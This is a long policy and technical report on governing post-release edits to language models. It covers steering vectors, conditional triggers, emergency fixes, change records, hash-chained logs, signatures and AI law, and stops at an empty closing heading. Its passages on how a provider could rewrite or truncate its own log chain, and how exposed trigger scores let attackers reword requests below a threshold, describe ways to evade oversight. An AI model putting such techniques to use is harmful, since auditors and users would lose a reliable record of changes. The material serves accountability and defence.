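Offline tests should cover the whole edit as it will run, including the trigger and any other edits already in place. Early prototypes of the Fable 5 safeguard disrupted the model's reasoning. Tests on a copy of the model should catch this kind of failure. Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector as a "patch" and repeating the safety tests whenever someone changes the vector, its strength or the layers where it acts.

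Engineers can test on-or-off edits unusually strictly by comparing the edited and original models. When a CAST trigger doesn't act, both models should give the same answer if engineers fix the random choices in sampling. Any difference beyond tiny rounding effects means that something is broken. This check doesn't work for weight edits or steering of variable strength, because they can change every answer a little. For those, reviewers can use a control from Anand and also test a random edit of the same size. If the real edit does much more damage than the random one, its size alone doesn't explain the damage, and what it changes is part of the problem.

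A small release is less informative about a concept-triggered edit than about an ordinary update. In the earlier example, 1% of a day's traffic is 10,000 requests. About two of them concern the concept, and the trigger wrongly activates on about ten others. These twelve requests are too few to change average user ratings much. If most requests about the concept come from a handful of organisations, a 1% sample may include none of those organisations.

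The provider can get better evidence by first running the trigger on all traffic with the edit switched off. This shows which requests the edit would have changed, about 1,190 a day in the example. Reviewers can read a sample of these requests, within the limits of the provider's privacy terms, and count how many actually concern the concept. This does not show how the edit would change the answers, so the provider still needs the small release, along with test requests about the concept that staff send through the live system.

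Rolling back a steering vector should be quick, and Si and colleagues list easy reversal as an advantage of such methods. But serving software often stores activations from earlier in a conversation, so a conversation that began under the edit may still be affected until the software recomputes them. Removing one edit may also expose a problem that it was masking. For weight edits, OpenAI's 24-hour rollback shows how long a large service can take to reload the old file. Whoever is on call should have the authority to start a rollback without waiting for the people who approved the edit.

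### When a fix cannot wait

If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, a two-week staged release gives them two more weeks to do so. Requiring the full sequence in every case could do more harm than a clumsy edit.

Some tests are fast enough for an emergency. Automated checks on a few thousand saved requests need little human time, and the two people who release the fix can at least confirm that it blocks the attack and that the model still does ordinary work. A provider can also agree on certain types of fix in advance, as makers of some medical devices already do with their regulator. The remaining tests can run while the emergency edit is live, before it expires unless approved.

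The expiry limits the damage from a mistake. Suppose a hastily written trigger acts wrongly on 1% of a million requests a day. The edit will have spoiled about 30,000 answers if it lapses after 72 hours, but more than 3.6 million if everyone forgets about it for a year. The serving software should enforce the deadline itself by checking the edit's end time before applying it. That is much harder for a weight edit than for a steering vector or a separate adapter, so weight edits are a poor choice for emergencies. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o failure in a similar way, with a prompt change on Sunday night as a stopgap and a slower rollback to deal with the cause.

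An automatic expiry could also remove a safeguard in the middle of an attack. Reviewers should be able to renew an edit once, for a fixed period, if they record the test results so far and evidence that the threat continues. If they still can't approve the edit when the renewal ends, the provider can switch to a less precise measure that users can see, such as refusing the affected requests or passing them to a weaker model. This will annoy more people than the edit would, but they will know what has happened and can complain.

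The emergency route should be open only for a threat that someone can describe and date. Anthropic gave speed of launch as one reason for hiding the Fable 5 safeguard, but it chose the launch date and could have moved it.

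## What to log and how to keep the log trustworthy

An emergency edit that expires after 72 hours may be gone before anyone complains about it, so investigators will depend on what the provider recorded at the time. For a concept-triggered edit, the provider needs a change record with one entry per edit and a trigger log with one entry for each time the edit acted.

Suppose a locksmith complains that on 12 November a model refused to explain a lock it had explained in October. An investigator can use the change records to list the edits in force that day, find one about electronic locks, and see who approved it and how it performed in tests. But models refuse for many reasons, and only the trigger log can show whether the edit acted on this locksmith's request. With only the trigger log, the investigator would know that edit 117 had acted 3,000 times, but not what it was for or who had approved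 it.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need the model version, prompt and settings in use that day, and the approvals behind them. In many companies these facts are scattered across release logs, settings files and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that records human decisions, including approvals and waivers, in the same dated sequence as technical events such as a changed setting or a triggered safeguard. They warn that the trail can establish the order of events but not which events caused others.

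A change record should include experiments as well as approved releases, and the configuration the model actually received as well as the change the engineer meant to make. When Claude Code got worse in spring 2026, Anthropic had trouble reproducing the faults partly because of two unrelated experiments, one of which hid the main bug in most sessions. A list of approved releases alone would have left out part of the explanation. xAI could date the update behind Grok's antisemitic posts to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, but the update had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI had to run experiments to find which lines were responsible.

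### A sample change record

In this invented example, the maker of an electronic lock has announced a flaw and needs six weeks to replace the affected units. Until then, the provider wants to edit its model so that it refuses requests for help opening that lock without a key. The edit is visible to users, so under the three-tier proposal it needs two reviewers from separate teams.

| Field | Entry |
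|---|---|
| Record number | 117 |
| Author | R. Lindqvist, model behaviour team |
| Approvers | M. Adeyemi, safety team; T. Castellano, reliability team |
| Reason | A published flaw lets anyone open the lock; the maker expects to replace all units by 14 December |
| Model version | Assistant 5.1, weights digest 7be1…c09d |
| Layers | Trigger reads layer 12; steering acts on layers 15 to 18 |
| Digests of the vectors | Condition vector 41fa…8e32; refusal vector c6d0…57b4 |
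| Threshold | Acts when similarity is above 0.31 |
| Strength | 2.0 |
| Scope | All users of the chatbot and the API, except the lock maker's own account |
| What users see | A refusal that mentions the flaw and the expiry date |
| Test results | Acted on 188 of 200 requests to open the lock, 6 of 500 harmless questions about locks, and none of 30,000 ordinary requests |
| Start | 2 November 2026, 14:00 UTC |
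| Expiry | 14 December 2026, 14:00 UTC, enforced by the serving software |
| Rollback target | Configuration 116, digest e350…1b7f; clear stored activations after removal |

The threshold entry includes the direction of the comparison as well as the number. The test results include the failures, so if someone later gets instructions for opening the lock, an investigator can see that the approvers knew the trigger missed 12 of 200 requests and accepted that.

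Some edits need a longer record. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) make a Llama 3 model answer in Hindi or Spanish by default. Across a range of layers, their method adds a shift toward the new language and applies a compensating negative shift to units associated with English. A form with room for only one vector and one layer would not hold enough to rebuild that edit.

An entry in the trigger log can be much shorter. It needs the number of the change record, the time, a request number, the trigger's score, where in the reply the edit began to act, and what the user saw. If the steering varies in strength, the software can log the highest strength in each reply, and the change record can state the strength at which the edit counts as acting. Requests that the trigger misses leave no entry, so the provider should also log the trigger's scores for a random sample of requests on which the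 edit did not act.

### What a digest can prove

The digests in the sample record are hashes, the short codes that servers compare before loading a signed file. A common formula, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and even a small change gives a very different one. For example, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There is no publicly known practical way to make a second file that matches a given digest.

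A provider can commit to a specific model without revealing its weights by publishing a hash of the model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes an auditing system in which the provider does this at launch. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that a public record stating that a certain model gave a certain answer does not prove that the model produced it, and that adding a hash of the weights does not make the model trustworthy.

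A digest of the weights file also stays the same when someone changes steering vectors or system prompts, which are stored elsewhere. In a statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI described the cause of Grok's July 2025 failure as "independent of the underlying language model". If so, an auditor who compared weights digests from before and after the update would have found no difference.

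Camargo (2026) proves in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that serving software can adjust token scores to produce any set of probabilities without changing the model's weights, provided that it uses only tokens the model could already have chosen. Suppose a model is equally likely to recommend either of two banks. If the software adds 0.47 to one bank's score and subtracts 0.92 from the other's, the probabilities become about 80% and 20%. Camargo concludes that auditing a model and auditing the deployed system are separate tasks.

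A provider can record the deployed system in a manifest, which lists every file that shapes an answer, along with each file's digest. The list should include the weights, adapters, steering vectors, trigger classifiers, system prompt, sampling settings, routing rules and serving code. A digest of the manifest then identifies the whole configuration. If someone changes one word of the system prompt, the prompt's digest changes, and so does the manifest's. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a scheme for proving remotely which model is running, similarly commits the provider to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule together.

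### Chaining the records together

Someone who wants to hide an edit may prefer to delete its record. A hash chain makes this detectable by building each record's digest partly from the one before:

H_i = SHA-256(H_(i−1) together with record i)

The first record has no earlier digest, so Ojewale and colleagues' software uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. The software stores every digest next to its record.

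Suppose a log has four records and someone deletes record 3. An auditor recalculates the chain from the start, and H_1 and H_2 match the stored values. The auditor then combines record 4 with H_2, but the provider's software had combined it with H_3, so the result does not match the stored H_4. Changing a single word in record 3 would cause a mismatch at H_3.

This protects against a clumsy intruder, but not against the company that keeps the log. The formula is public and the company has all the records, so it can delete record 3, recalculate H_4 from H_2, and recalculate every later value in moments. The new chain will pass every check. Removing the latest records is even easier because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) notes, any opening stretch of a valid chain is also a valid chain. A log cut off after record 2 looks like a log that never had more than two records. Adding a secret key to the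 calculation would stop an intruder who lacked the key, but a company that holds both the key and the log could still rewrite the log.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes the same objection to CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service for its cloud customers. CloudTrail protects logs with digests, but customers have to trust Amazon as the operator, so the digests don't help in a dispute with Amazon.

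The remedy is to lodge the latest digest and the number of records with someone outside the company, such as an auditor or a regulator. If the auditor holds H_4 and the number four, a rebuilt chain of three records will not match. The auditor learns nothing about the edits from the 32-byte digest. But the auditor must keep every digest it receives, or the company could rebuild the chain and lodge a new digest the next day. A company that lodges a digest once a day can still rewrite the records added since the last one. Lodging one every hour would limit this to an hour's records with little extra effort.

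A chained log can't reveal an edit that nobody recorded. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to collect the full set of model releases from registries, deployment logs and other systems, and to cross-check it against the change-management system. They then pick a sample and check the approvals and tests. An auditor could do the same for steering edits by taking the manifest digests from a few live servers without warning and looking for the change record that accounts for each one.

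### Signatures and public logs

A digest shows that a file has not changed, but not who released it. To show who released it, the provider signs the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Open Source Security Foundation's standard format for signing AI models. One signature covers a whole manifest, which can include weights, settings, datasets and the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The format also has a place for extra notes, where a provider could put the number of the change record, but these notes were not yet supported when the standard was launched.

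Anyone who obtains a leaked private key can sign as its owner. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains, the signer logs in with an existing account, gets a short-lived certificate, and signs the file. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log called Rekor. Anyone can use Rekor to look up who signed a file, but not which website distributed it.

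IBM offers signatures for its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental. Under its instructions, users have to download the model's files before they can verify them. The main limitation for hosted models is that customers never receive the files, so they can't verify them. Signing can stop the provider's own servers from loading an unapproved vector, but customers have to trust the provider that its servers check the signatures.

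Rekor is a transparency log, a public list that anyone can read and that the operator can add to but not secretly alter. The idea became established with Certificate Transparency, which lists the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Such logs usually arrange the records' digests in a tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one digest remains. To prove that a record is among a million others, the operator supplies about 20 digests, and the person checking uses them to recalculate the final digest.

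Apple went further with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for its phones. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that devices will send data only to servers that can prove they run publicly listed software. Apple also promised to publish the software for researchers to inspect. A provider that keeps its weights secret could not publish that much, but it could list the digest of each new manifest so that customers would know when something had changed, even though they couldn't tell what it was.

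If the provider published a digest of the log after each change, customers would know when a change had been made. Attackers would know too, and might start looking for a new safeguard to get around. The provider could instead publish a digest every hour, adding an empty record to the log if nothing had changed. This would protect the log equally well, but customers would learn less from it.

### A simulated credit pipeline

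The most detailed test of a chained change log comes from consumer lending. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that adapts its own credit checks when a regulator reinterprets a rule. The agents may change only the harness, which is the software around the model (the instructions, the logic for using tools, and the choice of which standard checks to run). The design pins the served model by digest and forbids changes to its weights, on the grounds that a reviewer can read changes to the harness but not to the weights.

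Every proposed change must pass an automatic gate, which tests it on past cases and writes a chained record before anything goes live. The record includes digests of the harness before and after the change. Across the experiments, the software wrote 540 logs containing 43,814 records, and all of them verified. This is good evidence that the logging works, but it doesn't show that the logs would withstand a dishonest company, because Akhtyamov controlled both the logs and the check.

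Records of rejected changes may be the most useful part of the log. In one run, regulators had changed how to calculate a person's stake in a company, and the old check was flagging too many customers. The first proposal was to stop treating an official listing, such as a sanctions entry, as a reason to flag anyone. It would have removed 287 false alarms and added only four, but it would also have turned 864 of 6,696 correct decisions into mistakes. The gate rejected it, and the rejection became the first record in the chain. An examiner who saw only approved changes would not know the system had proposed this.

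Overall, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none of those increased errors on a separate set of past cases. When Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a check for fewer visible errors, the system admitted 550 changes, 309 of which did harm.

These results come from a simulation with invented data and no language model. The agent was a fixed rule with some random errors, and the proposals came from a random search over a short list of edits. Pinning the model is therefore still an untested design commitment.

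Akhtyamov also warns that an auditable change does not guarantee reproducible behaviour. The bank can use the log to prove that its harness was the same on two days, but a hosted model could still answer differently because the provider had changed it or a tool had returned different data. To reproduce an answer, the bank would also need a pinned model version, fixed sampling settings, saved tool responses and a standard set of test questions to run regularly. The design suits a deployer, which usually can't edit the model. A provider could adopt the records and the gate, but the ban on changing anything except the harness would prevent it from editing model internals.

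### What the trigger log exposes

A trigger log lists people who raised a particular subject, whereas a change record contains little about users. If the edit concerns suicide, abortion or union organising, an entry that names someone could seriously harm them, even without the text of the conversation.

Leaving the text out can also make faults harder to find. In September 2025 Anthropic published a report on three bugs that had made Claude's answers worse. In a passage quoted by Willison, the company said its privacy controls had kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to find the bugs, unless users had submitted them as feedback. The table compares three levels of detail, with a suggestion for who should have access to each.

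| What the provider keeps | What an investigator can learn | What it exposes | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text of the request and reply | Whether the trigger was right and what the user received | Everything the user wrote | The user; named investigators, for one incident or a small random sample |
| Category only, with time, account and request number | Which requests and customers the edit affected | That this account raised the subject | The user; safety reviewers; an outside auditor |
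| Aggregate counts | Whether the edit acts more often than expected | Very little, unless the group is small | All staff, deployers, regulators and the public |

Counts are enough to spot a sudden rise but not to judge accuracy. In the earlier example of a million requests a day, a total of 1,190 trigger actions would not reveal that most were mistakes.

Category entries are the minimum needed to tell people that an edit affected them, and they make this possible without anyone reading those people's requests. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) proposes giving users a "route receipt" with each answer, which would include a request number, whether a fallback or safety measure was involved, and which details the provider had withheld. Schmalbach surveyed the documentation of eight AI platforms and serving systems in April 2026 and found parts of such a receipt in several,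 but no complete one. A receipt should leave out the trigger's score, because an attacker could use it to reword a request until it scored below the threshold.

Deployers should normally see only counts, because an employer that could read category entries might learn which of its staff had asked about whistleblowing. Ojewale and colleagues warn that the existence of logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers or users, and they recommend recording who reads the logs. Even a count of one may identify the person if a firm has only three employees, so the provider should withhold any figure below, say, ten.

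A provider can combine the levels by keeping counts indefinitely, category entries for some months, and the full text of a sample for a few weeks, unless the law requires longer retention. Deleting a user's text from a hash-chained record would break the chain. The provider can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its digest in the record. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) uses digests similarly, to let reviewers check which prompts researchers used without reading the prompts themselves.

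A digest can still reveal a short request. Someone who suspects that a user typed "how do I report my manager" can hash that sentence and look for a match. The software should add a long random number to each request before hashing it, and store the number with the text. Once the provider deletes both, the chain still verifies, and nobody can test guesses against the remaining digest.

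## What AI laws require when a model is changed

As of December 2026, few laws require a provider to keep a change record or a trigger log. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on changing an AI system after release, but those closest to change control do not apply until December 2027. The EU rules already in force for general-purpose models mainly require documentation. California requires a public report when a company deploys a substantially modified frontier model, and a similar New York requirement takes effect in January 2027. The White House has obtained voluntary commitments from six companies. None of the laws mentions steering vectors, so whether they cover them depends on how broadly their general wording is interpreted.

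### Which EU duties already apply

The AI Act (2024) regulates AI systems by their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities. An AI system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can perform many tasks. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring, grading students and judging creditworthiness, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices.

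The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October 2026 only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament researchers keep up to date.

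Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with its hidden safeguard in June 2026, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet fine providers for breaking them.

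### When an edit makes a high-risk system new

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. A conformity assessment checks whether a system meets those requirements, which cover matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment for a substantially modified system, even if only its current deployer will continue to use it (European Commission, *Article 43*).

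The definition is based on an edit's effect, regardless of the method. Suppose the first assessment of a hiring tool found that it shortlisted 30% of qualified men and 29% of qualified women. The provider then adds a steering vector to make the model write more concisely, and the figure for women falls to 22%. The vector changed no weights and has nothing to do with sex, but the tool no longer treats applicants as it did in the assessment, so the edit has probably affected its compliance. The provider would discover the change only by repeating the test.

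The Act's preamble sets a lower bar. The European Commission's *Recital 128* refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. If nobody has tested an edit, the provider should reassess under the preamble's wording because it cannot rule out an effect, but under the Article's wording it could argue that nobody has shown one. Courts use the preamble to interpret an article but cannot use it to override one.

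A new assessment is also a limited check, because Article 43 lets the provider assess its own system for most listed uses, including hiring. The company that made the edit therefore decides whether the edit was substantial and, if so, whether the edited system passes. Outside assessors mainly review some biometric systems, as well as products that already require outside assessment, such as many medical devices.

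CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, asks regulators for clearer guidance on which updates count as routine. It sorts risky changes by whether they occur in the model, the system around it, the safeguards, or the arrangements for human oversight. Fine-tuning changes the model, a revised system prompt that unlocks new abilities changes the system, and a new safety threshold changes the safeguards. A steering vector could fit any of these three categories, depending on its purpose.

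CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the regime, because companies might otherwise put off improving their systems. It also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification. Such a check would catch a steering strength that is raised in small steps, but it would also raise compliance costs.

#### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider set out, assessed and documented in advance, but only for systems that "continue to learn" after release. Installing a steering vector by hand is not learning by the system, so this exemption probably doesn't cover it. Article 3(23) has nearly the same effect, because a change that the provider foresaw in the first assessment is not a substantial modification.

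A careful plan might name the layers that engineers may steer, cap the steering strength, list the permitted subjects and state which tests each new vector must pass. Article 13 would require the provider to describe these planned changes in its instructions to deployers, so a company using the hiring tool would know what kinds of edit to expect. A less careful provider might write only that it may adjust the model's behaviour from time to time, and then claim to have foreseen any later change. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment, but that a change beyond the limits of the risk assessment could create new risks and lose the exemption. A plan that sets no limits should therefore offer little protection. The rules don't yet apply, so no regulator has had to judge such a plan.

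#### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), as the Omnibus rewords it, a high-risk system that is on the market before the rules start to apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. The Act's preamble treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 will therefore have a reason to avoid changing it, even when it needs a safety fix, and a reason to call any edit minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

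### Logs, documents and how long to keep them

Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 12 will require these systems to log events automatically, including events that help to identify a substantial modification. The Article specifies what the logs must contain only for some biometric systems, so a provider of any other system could log every request without noting that a trigger had acted. Article 17 requires a procedure for managing modifications, and Annex IV requires technical documentation to describe relevant changes made during the system's life. These two provisions come closest to requiring a change record, but neither specifies who must approve a change.

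The table lists the main retention periods in the AI laws and in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical and quality-management documents (Article 18) | Provider of a high-risk system | Ten years after the system goes on the market | Not yet in force |
| Automatic logs (Articles 19 and 26(6)) | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system, each for the logs it controls | Six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it | Not yet in force |
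| Earlier versions of a model's documentation (Code of Practice) | Providers that signed the transparency chapter | Ten years after the model goes on the market | Voluntary |
| Unredacted originals of published safety documents (California's SB 53) | Frontier developers that redact them | Five years | Binding |

Because providers must keep documentation for ten years but logs for only six months, an investigator could be missing part of the evidence. Suppose an edit affects a hiring tool in January 2028 and a rejected applicant complains in September. The documentation should still describe the edit, but the provider may have deleted the log that would show whether the edit affected her application. The ten-year period is also flawed because it runs from the day the system goes on the market. On a literal reading, the provider could discard the record of an edit made in the ninth year after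 only one more year.

### When the edit happens in someone else's model

The high-risk rules fit hosted models poorly. Providers and deployers have to keep only the logs under their control. If a recruitment firm builds a hiring tool on a hosted model, the model company holds the trigger log but is neither the provider nor the deployer of the tool, so the logging rules do not directly oblige anyone to keep that log.

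Under Article 25, a company takes over as the provider of a high-risk AI system, with all the duties that follow, if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or puts an ordinary AI system to a high-risk use. The recruitment firm becomes a provider in the third way when it sets up a general-purpose AI service to rank applicants, even though it has altered nothing inside the model. CERRE finds it less clear whether an employer becomes a provider when its staff use an ordinary AI assistant to summarise CVs and then rank the candidates themselves.

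Responsibility is harder to assign when the supplier makes the change. In one of CERRE's examples, a vendor replaces the model in a hiring tool with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. In another, a hospital uses a system that scores patients' risk before surgery, and the system's maker releases a planned update that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. Two other systems use those scores, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and one to detect deterioration after surgery. They may now perform worse, although nobody has changed them.

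A steering edit to a hosted model could have this effect on thousands of products at once. Read literally, Article 25 might make the model company the legal provider of every high-risk product that its edit substantially modified, because the rule covers any "other third party". That would be a surprising result, since the company would not know about most of those products, and regulators may well avoid it.

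CERRE also finds that the Act gives little guidance on how companies in the supply chain should tell one another about modifications. The Omnibus partly fills this gap by adding AI models to Article 25(4)'s list of components whose supplier must make a written agreement with the provider of the high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A recruitment firm could use this rule to ask for notice of edits and access to the trigger log entries for its own requests.

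Under the amended Article 25(2), if someone else turns an AI system into a high-risk one, the original maker must disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes. This duty does not apply if the maker has clearly specified that nobody may change the system into a high-risk one. The Omnibus adds fines for breaking either paragraph, but neither applies before December 2027.

### What providers of general-purpose models must document

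A hidden edit to an ordinary chatbot would usually fall outside the rules on substantial modification. Such chatbots don't undergo a conformity assessment, so there is no assessed baseline to compare the edited version with, as CERRE notes. The provider still has duties concerning the underlying model.

Article 53 requires the provider to write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. Annex XI lists the contents, which include the model's architecture, its number of weights, its training methods, and the main design choices with the reasons for them. Providers of models with systemic risk, the most capable ones, must also describe adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning, and explain how the system's software components feed into one another. A provider that uses a steering vector would struggle to describe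 those components accurately without mentioning the vector and its trigger. For less capable models the list is mostly about training, so a provider could more easily argue that a steering vector does not belong in it.

Companies that build AI systems on the model receive a shorter set of facts under Annex XII, such as its intended tasks, its licence and the maximum size of its inputs. None of these would change if the provider made the model evasive on one subject. However, Article 53 also requires documentation that gives these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A deliberate loss of ability is surely a limitation, so this requirement is the best argument in the Act for telling them about such an edit. A provider could reply that "limitations" refers to general weaknesses, and that the same provision protects its trade secrets.

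#### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The European Parliament points out that only harmonised standards create a legal presumption of compliance, so a signatory that follows the code may still have to defend its compliance.

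Under the transparency chapter, signatories update a model's documentation when the information in it changes, including for new versions of the same model. The standard form includes an entry for evidence of the model's authenticity. For a hosted model, the address customers use to reach it is sufficient. That address stays the same when the provider edits the model, so the entry would not reveal the edit. A digest of the whole configuration would reveal it, because the digest would change.

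The safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk and requires more. Signatories write a report that justifies why the model's risks are acceptable, and they update it if something materially undermines the justification, such as a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities (its behavioural tendencies). When a deliberate change to the model leads to an update of the report, the provider must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change. The updated report must contain a changelog with a version number, a date and the reasons for the update. These rules amount to change control for a steering vector that affects systemic risk, but the chapter requires no new report for other steering vectors.

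The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI) examines the chapter's commitment on who is responsible for risk. Each signatory must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Giving ownership and assurance to different people resembles separation of duties. But the commitment covers how the whole company manages systemic risk, and a provider could meet it without requiring a second person to approve each edit.

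### The one-third threshold

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to Freshfields. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

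By a rough calculation, making a steering vector takes far less compute than the threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token, and running it takes about two. Making a steering vector by averaging activations only requires running the model on examples, which takes about a third as much compute per token as training. An engineer would therefore reach the threshold only by running about as many tokens through the model as were used to train it.

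Suppose the original model was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Lee and colleagues made their refusal vector from 10,000 pairs of texts. At 100 tokens per text, that is 2 million tokens, so a company would have to make five million such vectors to reach the threshold. Training an adapter on 10 million tokens would take about a millionth of the original computation, which is also far below the threshold.

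The threshold therefore misses all steering vectors and nearly all adapters and weight edits. It measures the effort behind a change, which is a poor guide to the change's effect. For instance, the vectors that Xiong and colleagues built from harmless examples weakened a model's refusals.

Lawyers might still argue that such an edit counts. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, treats significant change as the core test and the computing figure as a rule of thumb. On that reading, a company that used a steering vector to strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model could become its provider. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the one-third computing figure. A company that relied on that answer would have a decent defence.

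The threshold does not apply to a provider that edits its own model. According to Orrick, the guidelines treat everything the original provider does to a model after its main training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider therefore cannot avoid its duty to update the documentation by calling the edited version a new model. But an edit would not bring forward the August 2027 deadline for older models. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, so it could apparently edit the model in December 2026 without yet having to document the edit under Article 53.

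#### Other provisions that might apply

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. This might cover a hidden edit that pushed users towards ruinous loans, but probably not one that made answers about a rival's products vaguer, because the harm would be too small or too hard to prove.

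The Omnibus also gave the AI Office powers over most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. Under Article 75a, officials can inspect premises, demand explanations and order a company to retain the data needed to assess its compliance. If they suspected a prohibited edit, they could stop the provider from deleting its trigger log, but they could not recover a log that the provider had never kept.

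### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A system card is enough if it contains the required information, such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

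SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer must follow that framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company could decide that only new dangerous capabilities count, in which case most steering edits would need no report. If it chose a stricter test, such as requiring a report for any edit that deliberately makes answers worse, the law would require it to follow that test.

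Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers must not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. A company that secretly removed a safeguard against biological weapons but kept advertising it would probably break this rule. The rule would not stop a company from secretly making its model worse at tax advice.

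Incident reporting under SB 53 is narrower still. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. One such incident is an unauthorised modification of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The two unauthorised changes to Grok in early 2025 altered its prompt, so they would not have met this definition. An unauthorised steering vector would not meet it either, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Developers would have to report the steering vector only if it led to another listed incident, such as a loss of control that injured someone.

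New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it requires a report for a substantially modified model. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, a stricter deadline than California's. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

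### The White House accord

The federal commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

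These standards could affect model edits more than either state law does. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a second person to approve an edit. A standard for internal controls would be a natural place for such a rule, and an auditor could check a sample of change records against it. The standards might also be too general to cover individual edits. The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the standards arrive, so they may have to agree on the scope of the first audits without the standards. Ignoring the standards would break a company's promise to the White House but would not be illegal.

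### One hidden edit under each set of rules

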